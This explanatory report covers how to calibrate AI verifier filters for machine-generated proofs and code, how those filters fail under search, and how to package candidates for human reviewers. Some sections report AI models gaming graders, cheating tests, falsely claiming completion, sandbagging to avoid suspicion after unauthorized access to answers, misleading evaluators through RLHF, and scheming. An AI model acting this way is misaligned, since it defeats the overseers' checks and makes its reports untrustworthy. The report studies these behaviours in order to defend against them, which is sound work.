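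Better planted candidates come from the same generator and have been confirmed in some other way. For example, if a generator writes both a prose proof and a faithful Lean version, the Lean version can confirm the theorem, and an expert only has to check that the prose gives the same argument. Even these candidates are likely to favour fields where formalization is easy. A project should therefore use planted candidates to estimate the false-rejection rate and random audits to look for kinds of valid work that the planted candidates don't cover.

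### When to recalibrate

A reasonable schedule is to check the threshold regularly and recalibrate it after any major change. The numbers below suit a project that caps false rejections at 5 percent.

| When | What to do |
|---|---|
| Before first use | Set the threshold on at least 100 valid examples and measure both error rates on separate ones |
| With every batch | Compare the scores and the share passed with those of earlier batches |
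| Every month | Run 50 new planted candidates, audit a random sample of rejects, and update the reliability table |
| After a change of generator, verifier model, prompt or field, or a move to harder problems | Stop relying on the old threshold and calibrate again on new examples |
| After experts revise what counts as valid | Relabel the old examples before using them again |

If the filter rejects six or more of the 50 planted candidates, the project should recalibrate. If the true rejection rate were 5 percent, this would happen less than 4 percent of the time. A sudden change in the share of candidates passed is also a reason to investigate, though the cause may just be an improved generator.

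After a major change, the project should send all candidates to reviewers, or a random sample if there are too many, until it has enough new valid examples. It should also do this after switching to a better verifier model, because the same score may mean something different.

Each recalibration risks setting a threshold that breaks the cap. At 90 percent confidence, this may happen up to one time in ten, so a project that sets a new threshold every month could expect about one bad threshold a year. It can reduce the risk by changing the threshold only when a check fails, or by requiring 99 percent confidence, which takes at least 90 valid examples instead of 45.

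## How a filter fails when the generator searches against it

Calibration measures how often a filter passes invalid candidates when nobody is selecting for passes. Most research systems select for them by generating until a candidate passes, keeping the highest-scoring attempt, or training the generator on the filter's results. Invalid candidates then make up a larger share of what reviewers read than the calibration set suggested.

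### Sampling until something passes

Suppose 1 percent of a generator's attempts at a problem are valid, and the filter passes 95 percent of valid attempts and 10 percent of invalid ones. Of 10,000 attempts, 95 valid ones and 990 invalid ones pass, so about 9 percent of the passes are valid. With a million attempts, both counts would be a hundred times larger and the valid share would stay the same. If the filter passed only 1 percent of invalid attempts, the valid share would rise to about 49 percent.

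If the generator can't solve the problem, any answer that passes the filter is wrong, and with enough attempts one will almost certainly pass. At a false-pass rate of 10 percent, 20 independent attempts have an 88 percent chance of producing at least one pass. Lowering the rate to 1 percent only raises the number of attempts needed for roughly the same chance to about 200.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured the effect on short programming tasks. They used each task's standard tests as the verifier and a much larger set of hidden tests to check which passing programs were correct. Weaker models produced wrong programs that passed the standard tests more often than stronger models did. In many cases, a weak model with unlimited attempts would still have been less accurate than GPT-4o with one attempt.

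When a system stops at the first pass, the share of false passes also rises with the number of attempts. Easy tasks pass early, so the tasks that still need attempts are mostly hard ones, on which wrong programs are more common. Stroebl and colleagues describe this with a simple model. For Llama 3.1 8B, they classed 58 percent of tasks as easy, with 87 percent of attempts correct, and the rest as hard, with 13 percent correct. The tests passed every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. Those values give the following results:

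| Attempt | Chance that the task is hard | Share of passes that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First | 42% | 16% |
| Second, after one rejection | 83% | 42% |
| Third, after two rejections | 97% | 58% |

If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, the third attempt does more harm than good on average, even if computing is free. In the actual experiment, when a wrong program did four times as much harm as a correct one did good, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models shown. When the harm was great enough, the best limit was zero.

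These limits are too strict for most research filters. Stroebl and colleagues counted the harm of using a faulty program, whereas a false pass in a research project usually wastes only a review. The models they tested are also old, and for some of them the share of false passes rose much more slowly. But with any model, a pass after many rejections is weaker evidence than a pass on the first attempt.

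Keeping the highest-scoring attempt has a similar weakness, seen in Cobbe and colleagues' word problems and in the docking of very large libraries. *ROC-n-reroll* proves that the verifier's ROC curve determines accuracy on a given problem, both when keeping the highest-scoring attempt and when sampling until one passes. Sampling until one passes did better for the same amount of computing. A stricter threshold helps only if it removes invalid candidates faster than valid ones, which it won't do if the highest scores belong to artefacts.

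Using the verifier earlier in the search does not avoid the problem. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* examined systems that score partial solutions and continue only the promising ones. These systems beat plain repeated sampling when they drew few samples but fell behind it when they drew many, because the verifiers misranked some partial solutions. The generators were small models with 7 billion parameters, so the number of samples at which such systems fall behind may be quite different today.

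False passes do more damage when the system builds on them. Some mathematical agents store every lemma that passes and reuse it in later proofs. Liu compares the buildup of false lemmas under a weak verifier to a denial-of-service attack. If 5 percent of stored lemmas are false and a proof uses ten of them, the chance that at least one is false is about 40 percent. A project should therefore use a stricter threshold for lemmas it plans to reuse than for results it sends straight to reviewers.

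### Why a second verifier helps less than expected

Requiring a candidate to pass two verifiers seems like an easy way to cut false passes. If each passes 10 percent of invalid candidates and their mistakes are independent, only 1 percent pass both. But a step that fools one verifier may well fool the other. For two verifiers with the same false-pass rate f and a correlation r between their mistakes, the share of invalid candidates that pass both is

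f² + r · f(1 − f)

If two verifiers each pass 10 percent of invalid candidates and their mistakes have a correlation of 0.5, both will pass 5.5 percent of invalid candidates. If 1 percent of all candidates are valid and the pair passes 90 percent of those, reviewers would read about 7 candidates for each valid one. They would read about 2 if the verifiers' mistakes were independent, and 11 with the single verifier from the earlier example.

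Measured correlations between language models are high enough to matter. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how one sentence relates to another, for instance whether it follows from it or contradicts it. The correct label for each of 1,000 items was the majority answer of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. Kohli converts such a correlation into an equivalent number of independent votes, where k is the number of judges:

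k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Because their errors are correlated, these nine judges are equivalent to only 2.2 independent judges, and adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that number above 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0 percent of items, compared with 71.8 percent for its best member. Independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94 percent. When all nine judges agreed, they were still wrong 9 percent of the time.

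Some of those errors may be reasonable readings, because Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed. Judging a proof is also a different task, but if false passes on proofs had the same correlation of 0.39, two verifiers that each pass 10 percent of invalid proofs would both pass about 4.5 percent of them.

Better models may not solve this. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, whereas random choices among the wrong answers would have matched a third of the time. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

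Newer models show the same pattern. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) studied Jev, a judge that works like a classifier and returns probabilities without writing out its reasoning. The researchers expected Jev to make different mistakes from ordinary language models. But on the items where Jev was most confidently wrong, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash gave the same wrong answer 96 percent of the time. The expected rate for independent errors was 50 percent. More expensive models from the same companies made those errors too.

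The items were essays, chatbot replies and similar texts that people had rated against a rubric, so some of the shared errors may come from rating conventions missing from the judges' instructions. A research filter would also have this problem, since every judge would misapply the same unstated standard. A project should never multiply two verifiers' error rates to estimate how often both will pass an invalid candidate. It should run both verifiers on the same labelled invalid candidates and count how many pass both.

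### Do judges favour their own work?

Besides sharing the generator's blind spots, a judge built on the same model might prefer that model's writing. Several studies have reported such self-preference, but most of it may be confusion rather than preference. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that a model that answers a question wrongly is also likely to judge answers to that question badly, so it may choose its own wrong answer by mistake.

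A second comparison separated self-preference from poor judging of hard questions by replacing the judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge voted for both wrong answers equally often, it had no preference for its own work. On average, poor judging of hard questions accounted for 89.6 percent of the apparent self-preference, and only about half of the earlier findings remained statistically significant.

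The results varied by model. In one test, Llama 3.1 8B voted for its own wrong answers 33.5 percent of the time, but voted for other models' wrong answers even more often. Gemma 2 9B voted for its own 43.5 percent of the time, and 22.9 percentage points of that remained after the correction. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) found no self-preference when a model judged summaries, but it tested only one model this way and couldn't have detected a small effect.

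Small trials of self-review often don't show which of these explanations is right. In *Proof Left as an Exercise for the Reader*, a blogger asked two older models to review six of their own wrong competition proofs. OpenAI's o3-mini-high approved five and Gemini 2.5 Pro approved two. Neither model judged the other's proofs, so o3-mini-high may simply have been a lenient judge.

Using a judge from another model family removes any preference for the generator's own style, but it doesn't help with problems that are too hard for both models. Research filters mostly handle such problems, so a project should compare judges on wrong proofs of hard problems, including some written by models other than the generator.

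### When the filter's score becomes the training reward

Repeated sampling doesn't change the generator, so the filter's false-pass rate on a given problem stays the same. Training the generator to score well on the filter can raise that rate. In the first example, about 11 percent of attempts passed, and 9 percent of those were valid. Suppose training raises the share of invalid attempts that pass from 10 to 30 percent, and the generator solves no more problems. The pass rate then rises to 31 percent, which looks like progress, but only 3 percent of passes are valid.

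Researchers first studied this failure closely in reward models, which predict how people would rate a model's output. Gao and colleagues (2022), cited by Stroebl and colleagues, found that optimising against a reward model can make true performance worse.

More recent evidence suggests that reinforcement learning can also teach a model to work out what its grader wants. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points of a training run that included no safety training. A model that wants to please the grader and one that wants to do the task properly behave alike as long as the grader rewards proper work. The researchers therefore changed what the models believed about the grader:

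1. They made two copies of the same version of o3.
2. They trained one copy on invented documents, which described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences.
3. They gave both copies a coding task that could be finished only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.
4. They compared how often each copy broke the promise.

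For an early version of o3, the copy that believed the grader rewarded finishing broke its promise 40 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for the other copy. For a late version, the figures were 87 and 9 percent. In 14 coding evaluations, the models also became more likely, on average, to follow the grader's preferences over those of users or developers during training. A version of gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on tests was more than twice as sensitive to the grader's preferences as the original.

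OpenAI did not release these versions of o3, and the size of the trend varied between evaluations. Nobody has run the same experiment on models that write proofs or design experiments. Still, the result suggests that a generator that has learned to predict graders in general could apply that skill to a filter it has never seen, a risk that a list of known loopholes would not cover.

The incentive to game the filter is strongest on problems the generator can't solve, because it can pass only with incorrect work. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites results from two developers' own evaluations. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had completed the task in 29 percent of samples. An open conjecture may also be impossible for the generator to resolve, and the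 project can't know this in advance.

### Testing the defences

One defence is to keep a second verifier out of both training and search. Stroebl and colleagues used hidden tests this way and found wrong programs that the standard tests had passed. If the pass rate rises on the first verifier during training but not on the hidden one, the generator is probably learning to exploit the first. The hidden verifier must have different weaknesses, so another prompt for the same model is a poor choice. It also becomes less useful each time the project consults it. For example, a team that trains 50 generators and keeps the one with the best hidden score has also selected for the hidden verifier's mistakes.

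Højmark and colleagues' work points to a further limit. A generator that correctly predicts what the hidden verifier rewards will score well, whether or not it would behave well without a verifier. The project should therefore have experts read some of the highest-scoring candidates from the search itself.

Using judges from different families is worthwhile, but the benefit soon levels off. In Kohli's panel, five judges provided on average 90 percent of the independence of all nine. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11 percent of the gap between the panel and independent judges. In a simulation by Rao and Callison-Burch, sending Jev's uncertain verdicts to a language model gained at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge, even with the best possible threshold.

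The evidence for mechanical checks is better. Stroebl and colleagues treat proof checkers as the exception to their result, because a generator can sample indefinitely against a checker with no false passes without lowering the quality of what passes. In practice, the specification gap and the occasional exploited bug still cause some false passes.

A check can also be useful because it brings in outside information. In the blog experiment, Gemini based its proof of an open Erdős problem on a theorem that wasn't in the textbook it cited. A fresh session of Gemini confirmed the theorem without web search but rejected it with web search. *JuryProbe* (2026) applies this idea to panels of fact-checking judges. It estimates when the judges are likely to miss the same error, then sends those "accept" decisions to a verifier that consults sources.

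Limiting attempts per problem helps when the project doesn't know which problems the generator can solve. Suppose there is an even chance that it can solve a given problem, in which case 1 percent of its attempts are valid, and the filter has the error rates from the first example. The first attempt to pass the filter has about a 4 percent chance of being valid. Each time reviewers find that a passing attempt is wrong, it becomes less likely that the generator can solve the problem. After eleven wrong ones, or about 110 attempts in total, the next to pass has a 2.3 percent chance of being valid, which is below the 2.5 percent at which reading a proof was worthwhile in the earlier example. The project should then stop sending reviewers solutions to that problem until it has a better generator or filter.

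A limit on attempts can keep the generator from solving hard problems that take thousands of tries. With a sound proof checker, the only reason to set a limit is the cost of computing.

Reviewers should also know how many attempts the system made. Otherwise they can't tell a pass on the first attempt from one that came after many rejections. The count should include failed runs, earlier versions of the prompt and attempts by other models. The pipeline should record it automatically, because a researcher who reports attempts from memory may leave out the ones that seemed unimportant. No study seems to have directly tested whether disclosing the count improves reviewers' decisions, and the count will miss attempts made outside the pipeline. It also adds little for a formal proof, because the number of attempts doesn't affect whether the proof is sound.

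### Research without a decisive test

Some research has neither a proof checker nor a quick experiment. AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend, is an important case because some researchers hope to have AI systems do much of it. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), argues that the difficulty depends on how people evaluate the work:

| Kind of work | How people evaluate it | Example from alignment research |
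|---|---|---|
| Improving a number | A clear measurement | Reducing how often a model cheats on tests |
| Normal science | Experiments, predictions and mathematics | Finding whether training on insecure code changes a model's other behaviour |
| Conceptual research | Thinking and argument | Deciding whether a safety strategy would work on much more capable systems |

For experimental alignment research, a filter can run the code, recalculate the statistics, check that the data match the description, and repeat an experiment on another model. These experiments run on computers, so they can be repeated faster than experiments in biology. For conceptual work, a filter can check citations, formal steps and internal consistency, but it can't reliably judge whether the main argument is right. Expert labels for calibrating the filter would also be unreliable, because philosophers and forecasters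 still disagree after long debate.

Carlsmith is fairly optimistic because automated empirical research could improve the methods for evaluating conceptual work. For instance, researchers could insert subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments and measure whether AI assistance helps people find them. They could also train a system on easy problems, test it on harder ones with known answers, and use the result to predict how well it will do on problems that nobody can check.

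A reply on LessWrong, *can we safely automate alignment research*, objects that research on AI capabilities eventually faces objective measures such as revenue, whereas alignment can be assessed only by human judgment, which may be faulty. It adds that a failure in capabilities research leaves room to try again. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute similarly argue that if nobody can evaluate the real task, nobody can confirm that success on easier tasks carries over to it. They also expect training on human approval to leave mainly the errors that reviewers don't notice.

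The main question is whether results on questions people can check predict performance on questions they can't. Carlsmith's experiments could provide useful evidence that a method works one or two steps up in difficulty, but not that it works at the last step, where a mistake could lead a developer to release a dangerous system. Bowkis and colleagues also argue their case without measurements, and they don't estimate how often such errors occur.

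A set of sound papers can still support a false conclusion. Suppose ten papers each provide evidence that a new AI system is safe, and each has a 20 percent chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. If all ten depend on one assumption that has a 20 percent chance of being false, the chance is at least 20 percent. A filter that examines papers one at a time can't detect this dependence. Bowkis and colleagues note that current methods for splitting a hard judgment into easier ones don't solve the problem either, because somebody still has to combine answers whose errors are related. A project can at least require each paper to list its main assumptions, then check which conclusions would fail together.

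### If the generator might mislead on purpose

The generator errors discussed so far could all have come from limited ability or from training that rewarded the wrong thing. Researchers call a system a schemer if it strategically pursues a hidden objective. Carlsmith compares checking a schemer's work to reviewing an employee's code, where the review may catch every innocent mistake but miss a bug the employee is trying to hide.

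If the generator might be scheming, the filter's measured error rates are less trustworthy. They apply only if new candidates resemble the ones used for calibration, but a scheming generator could produce honest work whenever it expected a check and mislead only when a false pass mattered. The false-pass rate on those few misleading candidates could be far higher than the average. A verifier built on the same model would offer little protection, since it might pursue the same objective.

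A model that cheats on a test may also deliberately avoid a perfect score. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic report about a Claude Mythos model that gained unauthorized access to the correct answers for a task. It then submitted a deliberately worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". This shows that a model can adjust its work to avoid suspicion, though not that this model had a long-term hidden goal. A project therefore shouldn't treat an unremarkable score as evidence of honesty.

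A schemer could also withhold good research, and a filter can only pass what the generator submits. Carlsmith describes three ways to deal with scheming: use systems in which it doesn't arise, detect and prevent it, or get useful work from a schemer despite its intentions. The third depends most on the filter, and Carlsmith considers it frightening.

In that situation, a project should give most weight to checks whose result doesn't depend on the author's intentions, such as a formal proof of a statement that people wrote, or an experiment that an independent team designed and ran on its own computers. If a filter can judge an argument only by how convincing it seems, the argument should not count as screened, however many models approve it. Human experts must then judge much of conceptual alignment research, and a wrong but persuasive argument can mislead them too.

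## Handing what passes to human reviewers

A filter removes most candidates with obvious errors, so the errors that reach reviewers tend to be subtle. Suppose that 80 of 100 wrong proofs contain an obvious error and the other 20 a subtle one, and that reviewers miss 2 percent of obvious errors and 30 percent of subtle ones. Without a filter, reviewers would accept 7.6 of the 100 proofs on average. If a filter first rejects 95 percent of the proofs with obvious errors and 30 percent of those with subtle errors, 18 remain, 14 of them with subtle errors. Reviewers would accept 4.3 of these on average.

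The filter has nearly halved the number of wrong proofs that reviewers accept, but the reviewers' miss rate has risen from 8 to 24 percent. This rate is the m in the rule for deciding which candidates are worth reviewing, so a project should measure it on candidates that have passed the filter. In the earlier example, where accepting a mistake did as much harm as losing 5,000 expert-days, raising m from 5 to 24 percent raises the threshold for review from 72 to 92 percent.

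This calculation assumes that reviewers read as carefully as before. They may not, because people tend to trust a machine's verdict and check less (automation bias). If knowing about the filter made reviewers miss 54 percent of subtle errors instead of 30 percent, they would accept as many wrong proofs as with no filter.

### Training on human approval

A generator can also learn to make mistakes that people overlook. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with two small models in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce answers that are predicted to get high human ratings. One model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs. A pilot study had found that people usually test a program with two or three simple inputs, so the researchers rewarded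 the programming model for passing the two simplest tests available.

Thirty-five evaluators then saw the model's argument for one of two answers and had three minutes per question to decide which answer was right. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests. The evaluators didn't know whether an answer came from before or after training. The table covers only problems that the model got wrong both times.

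| Task | What the training rewarded | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Predicted ratings of arguments about such passages | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions | Predicted preferences of chatbot users | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | Passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely changed how often the models were right. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, but those programs were harder to read, and a wrong one could pass all of the three to five tests an evaluator wrote. The question-answering model invented evidence both before and after training, but after training the invented evidence was more convincing and the model's arguments were more consistent.

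These error rates come from models with 7 billion parameters and evaluators who had minutes rather than days, so they are not estimates of current rates. A specialist with a day to read a proof should do better, but would also face a much stronger generator. The mechanism still matters to anyone who trains a generator on reviewers' verdicts, or on a filter that imitates them. When Wen, Zhong and colleagues rewarded actual correctness rather than evaluators' verdicts, the model's wrong answers misled people far less often.

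### Critics that find bugs and invent them

Language models can also help reviewers find errors. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, an OpenAI model from the GPT-4 family that writes critiques of code. To train it, contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT, described each bug, and rated several critiques of the altered code. CriticGPT then found many more inserted bugs than contractors did, although the contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each critique.

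In another experiment, contractors started from a form that already contained CriticGPT's comments. They often kept or deleted these comments, but less often added their own. Their critiques were more comprehensive than those of people working alone, but contained more invented bugs and trivial complaints. They were about as comprehensive as critiques from CriticGPT alone, and contained fewer invented bugs.

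McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on answers that a contractor had rated flawless. When it reported a problem, a reviewer who saw the critique substantially lowered the rating 24 percent of the time. Without critiques, second contractors gave similarly low ratings to only 6 percent of "flawless" answers. Part of this difference comes from selection, since the answers CriticGPT flagged were more likely to be flawed.

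No controlled experiment seems to have tested how today's AI critics affect specialists who review research. The closest is the randomized study of reproducibility checks, in which teams with AI assistance did no better than teams without it. GPT-5-mini's objections to olympiad proofs were more encouraging. Half of those that experts reread exposed critical errors that graders had missed, but a weaker model's objections were mostly nonsense. A project therefore has to test its own critic before deciding how much of its output reviewers should see.

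### What to send with a candidate

In *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild*, Acuaviva and Acuaviva (2026) checked AI-generated proofs in functional analysis by hand. They describe the work as reading the proof, confirming that each cited result applies, comparing the claim with the original problem, and rewriting the argument clearly. A review package should make this work faster but leave the judgment to the reviewer.

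| Item | What to include |
|---|---|
| Claim | The original wording, the meaning chosen for each ambiguous phrase, and any formal statement |
| Dependencies | Every cited theorem with a precise reference and its assumptions, plus unproved lemmas, data and code |
| Checks | Each check, the file and software version it used, and which part of the claim it covers |
| Objections | Every unresolved objection, the passage it concerns, and what would fail if it were right |
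| Attempts | All attempts at the problem, including failures, and any human help |
| Source | The original document, not only text extracted from it |

An example from Eigner and colleagues shows why the claim and the checks need so much detail. They asked their system to check the claim that the maximum of xe^(−x) for x ≥ 0 is 0.37. The maximum is 1/e, or about 0.3679, so the system split the claim into two versions before running any tool. It then checked both versions with Lean and two mathematical computing programs, Wolfram Language and MATLAB.

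| Meaning of the claim | Wolfram Language | MATLAB | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| The maximum is exactly 0.37 | Refuted | Inconclusive | Refuted |
| The maximum rounds to 0.37 | Proved | Inconclusive | Proved |

A package labelled only "verified by two tools" would hide the choice the reviewer must make. Eigner and colleagues also restrict the wording of results. A report may use "proved" only for a general proof or an exact certificate, and must otherwise use phrases such as "checked on examples" or "numerically supported". For each check, the system writes a literal description of what the code did, for instance that it tested an identity for only one pair of numbers. This seems sensible, but Eigner and colleagues tried it on only two claims and haven't measured whether it saves time or helps people find errors.

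The original document belongs in the package because converting a file can change its mathematics. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes an objection to one of OpenAI's ten results from August. The proof used a bar over a symbol to mean that an event did not occur. Software that extracted the text from the PDF dropped the bar, so the probability that the event did not occur became the probability that it did. The objection was plausible for the altered formula, but the auditors withdrew it after looking at the typeset page.

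The Erdős problems site has published guidance on how to increase confidence that AI-generated proofs are correct. Tao recommended it in February 2026 and thought much of it would apply beyond Erdős problems. He particularly favoured Lean proofs, but warned that one written by AI without an expert's supervision could still be worthless. A package with a Lean proof should therefore include the list of axioms and identify who wrote the formal statement and who checked it.

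Producers often leave the number of attempts out of their announcements. Epoch AI notes that they also frequently omit how much computing they used, and that it is often unclear how much mathematicians helped or whether the solution was already in the literature. Reviewers need to know about human help mainly to assign credit, but knowing of a possible earlier source can also save them time, because they can compare its argument with the new one.

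### Standard forms of disclosure

If every producer packages its results differently, reviewers will waste time looking for the same facts in different places. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) asks authors for a section on the tools and computing they used, complete references to earlier results, and formal proofs where feasible. *From Formulation to Articulation* (2026), a survey of AI in information theory, says authors should also state who verified the essential steps and what any numerical certificate establishes.

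*From Solvers to Research* proposes a fuller checklist for formal mathematics. It covers whether the statement matches the intended problem, what the checks verified, how the system worked and what resources it used, which files are available, what humans contributed, and how original and important the result is. The survey also distinguishes rebuilding a released proof from rerunning the process that found it. A reviewer usually needs only the rebuilt proof, but estimating the generator's success rate requires information about the whole process.

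Software could collect much of this automatically. *A Vision for the Future of an AI-Integrated Research Ecosystem* (2026) suggests that a journal or conference pilot a machine-readable record of AI assistance in its submission system. According to *Making AI-Assisted Claims Independently Challengeable* (2026), existing standards could supply the format. PROV, for example, records which people and programs produced a file and what they produced it from, while RO-Crate packages research files together. It is still unclear whether a project can record everything without making the experts' work impractical. Reviewers should get a one-page summary, with the complete record available if they need it.

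### What to show before the first reading

Showing reviewers the filter's score could help them decide how long to spend on a candidate. It could also make them less careful with high-scoring candidates, including any from a system that had learned to exploit the filter. Seeing the score also makes reviewers' verdicts less reliable as labels, because the filter looks more accurate if reviewers defer to it. It therefore seems best to use the score to choose candidates but hide it from reviewers until they have recorded a verdict. Reviewers can see the results of mechanical checks earlier, because knowing that Lean has accepted a proof lets them skip the steps and concentrate on the statement.

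The case for showing objections early is stronger, since CriticGPT's comments helped people find more problems. But reviewers who start from a list may check only the list, and the filter rated the objections to a passed candidate as minor or doubtful. If many are false, they could also lead a reviewer to reject a valid candidate. A reasonable compromise is to start with the objections that take a minute to settle, such as a citation that may not exist, and show the rest after the reviewer has recorded a first verdict. The project should keep both this verdict and the final one to see whether the objections changed reviewers' minds, and in which direction.

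A project could test this by planting errors in valid proofs, as the contractors did with code, and telling reviewers that some candidates contain planted errors. Detecting a rise from 70 to 85 percent in the share of errors found would take about 120 flawed proofs with early objections and 120 without. Few projects can review that many alone, so most would have to pool their results.

A smaller number of planted errors can also be used to estimate m. If reviewers miss 6 of 40, the best estimate is 15 percent, though the true rate could be from about 6 to 30 percent. Natural errors may be harder or easier to spot than planted ones.

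### Ordering the queue

If reviewers can't read everything that passes, ranking the candidates gives them more valid results for their time. McAleese and colleagues found a similar benefit when looking for flawed answers. Starting with the answers whose critiques scored highest raised the chance of catching a flaw and reduced the number of invented flaws, though they give no figures for the gain.

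With a strict ranking, though, the team doesn't learn how many of the lower-ranked candidates are valid. Suppose it has 50 reviews to assign, and 20 percent of the top-ranked candidates are valid, compared with 5 percent of the other candidates that passed. If the team gave five of those reviews to random candidates from the second group, it would find 0.75 fewer valid results on average, but it would get some evidence about whether the ranking still works. Auditing rejected candidates would take separate reviews.

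Eigner and colleagues propose sending people first to claims with ambiguous wording, conflicting tool results or serious mismatches between the claim and the check. They acknowledge that a claim would raise no warnings if every tool misinterpreted it in the same way. The random part of the queue should therefore include candidates with no warnings. Whatever the selection rule, each reviewer should get the day's candidates in random order, because a ranked list reveals the score.

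### One reviewer or two

A team can read twice as many candidates with one reviewer per candidate as with two. A second reviewer catches some errors that the first misses, but fewer if they tend to miss the same errors. If each reviewer misses 24 percent of errors, both will miss about 6 percent if their mistakes are independent, and about 15 percent if their mistakes have a correlation of 0.5.

A second review is most useful for candidates that the first reviewer accepts. Suppose 20 of the 100 candidates that pass screening are valid, and the first reviewer accepts all 20 along with 19 of the 80 invalid ones. Sending only these 39 to a second reviewer takes 139 reviews, compared with 200 if every candidate is reviewed twice, and catches as many of the errors the first reviewer missed. The second reviewer should not see the first one's report before recording a verdict.

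This arrangement does not help when the first reviewer wrongly rejects a valid candidate. To catch these errors, another expert can check the reviewer's objection against the original document, which usually takes much less time than a full review. Such a check would have refuted the withdrawn objection about the missing bar.

### Turning verdicts into labels

A simple "accept" or "reject" is a poor label, because a reviewer may reject a paper for bad writing or accept it without checking the hardest step. Sienicki and Sienicki separate confirmed errors, unresolved gaps, omissions that a reader can fill without changing the claim, and checking that was too shallow to support a judgment. The website *Problem Hunting with LLMs* has further labels, including "technicality" for a solution that meets the formal statement but misses the intended problem. A filter could use these findings as follows:

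| Reviewer's finding | Label for the filter |
|---|---|
| Confirmed error that breaks the result | Invalid, with the location of the error |
| Solves the stated problem only on a technicality | Invalid, with a note to correct the problem statement |
| Missing derivation that a reader can supply | Valid |
| Correct but trivial | Valid, with a separate rating for importance |
| Necessary step without enough justification | Unresolved until someone supplies or refutes the step |
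| Checking too shallow to judge | Unresolved until another reviewer reads it |

It is better to report precision as a range than to leave out unresolved cases, which would make the filter's measured performance depend on the easiest candidates. If reviewers judge 10 of 40 passed candidates valid and 25 invalid, and leave 5 unresolved, precision is between 25 and 37.5 percent.

Each label also needs a date, the version of the candidate, and a note of what the reviewer checked, so that the project can correct the label later. The record should state whether the reviewer used AI. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish reviews by people alone, by people with AI assistance, and AI-led reviews that a person checked and took responsibility for. If a reviewer relied on the model that runs the filter, the label is weak evidence that the filter was right. The project should also keep some labels out of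 training, for the same reason that it keeps a hidden verifier.

Reviewers have little reason to do this much work if nobody sees it. In *ProofForum*, Trombetti (2026) proposes a public repository of AI-generated proofs where people can point out gaps, repair arguments and certify results. Verification would count as a mathematical contribution. Trombetti has submitted several proofs without checking every detail, partly to see whether anyone else will. A public record could also save other groups from generating or checking the same argument again.

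### When reviewers disagree

OpenAI's August results included a proof of Ehrhart's conjectured inequality for the volumes of convex bodies. Neither of two reviews found an error, but one recommended minor revision and the other major revision, because several analytic steps were too compressed to check independently. Sienicki and Sienicki warn against averaging the two recommendations. A middling score would make the proof look moderately flawed, when the problem is that nobody has fully verified it. They classify the proof as incompletely verified, with possible gaps in the presentation.

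A project should likewise publish both verdicts, the exact step in dispute, and what would settle it. A third expert can then read that step rather than the whole proof. Until the dispute is settled, the candidate should count as unresolved in the filter's statistics, even if most reviewers would accept it.

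## What complete screening pipelines have delivered

Several groups have run complete pipelines, from a generator's attempts at research problems to experts' verdicts, and published counts for the main stages. The counts give a fair idea of each filter's precision, but only a lower limit for the share of attempts that were correct, because hardly anyone read what the filters rejected.

### Aletheia on 700 Erdős problems

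In the first week of December 2025, Google DeepMind ran its agent Aletheia on all 700 problems that the Erdős database then listed as open. Aletheia writes proofs in ordinary language and has a built-in language-model verifier. The team could not have read an answer to every problem, so people read only the 212 that the verifier marked as potentially correct (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026, *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*).

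| Outcome | Answers | Share of graded answers |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected by the verifier | 488 | Not graded |
| Passed, but too ambiguous to grade | 12 | Not graded |
| Passed, fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Passed, correct only for an unintended reading of the problem | 50 | 25% |
| Passed, correct for the intended problem | 13 | 6.5% |

The filter's precision was 31.5 percent counting every answer that proved the statement as Aletheia read it, and 6.5 percent counting only those that answered the question Erdős meant to ask. People graded 200 answers to find 13 that met the second standard, or about 15 for each valid one. Only 4 of the 13 seemed to be new, so people graded 50 answers for each new result.

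Most of the flawed proofs that the verifier passed contained ordinary mathematical errors. It passed 22 percent of the flawed proofs if every proof it rejected was flawed, and a higher share if some of those were correct.

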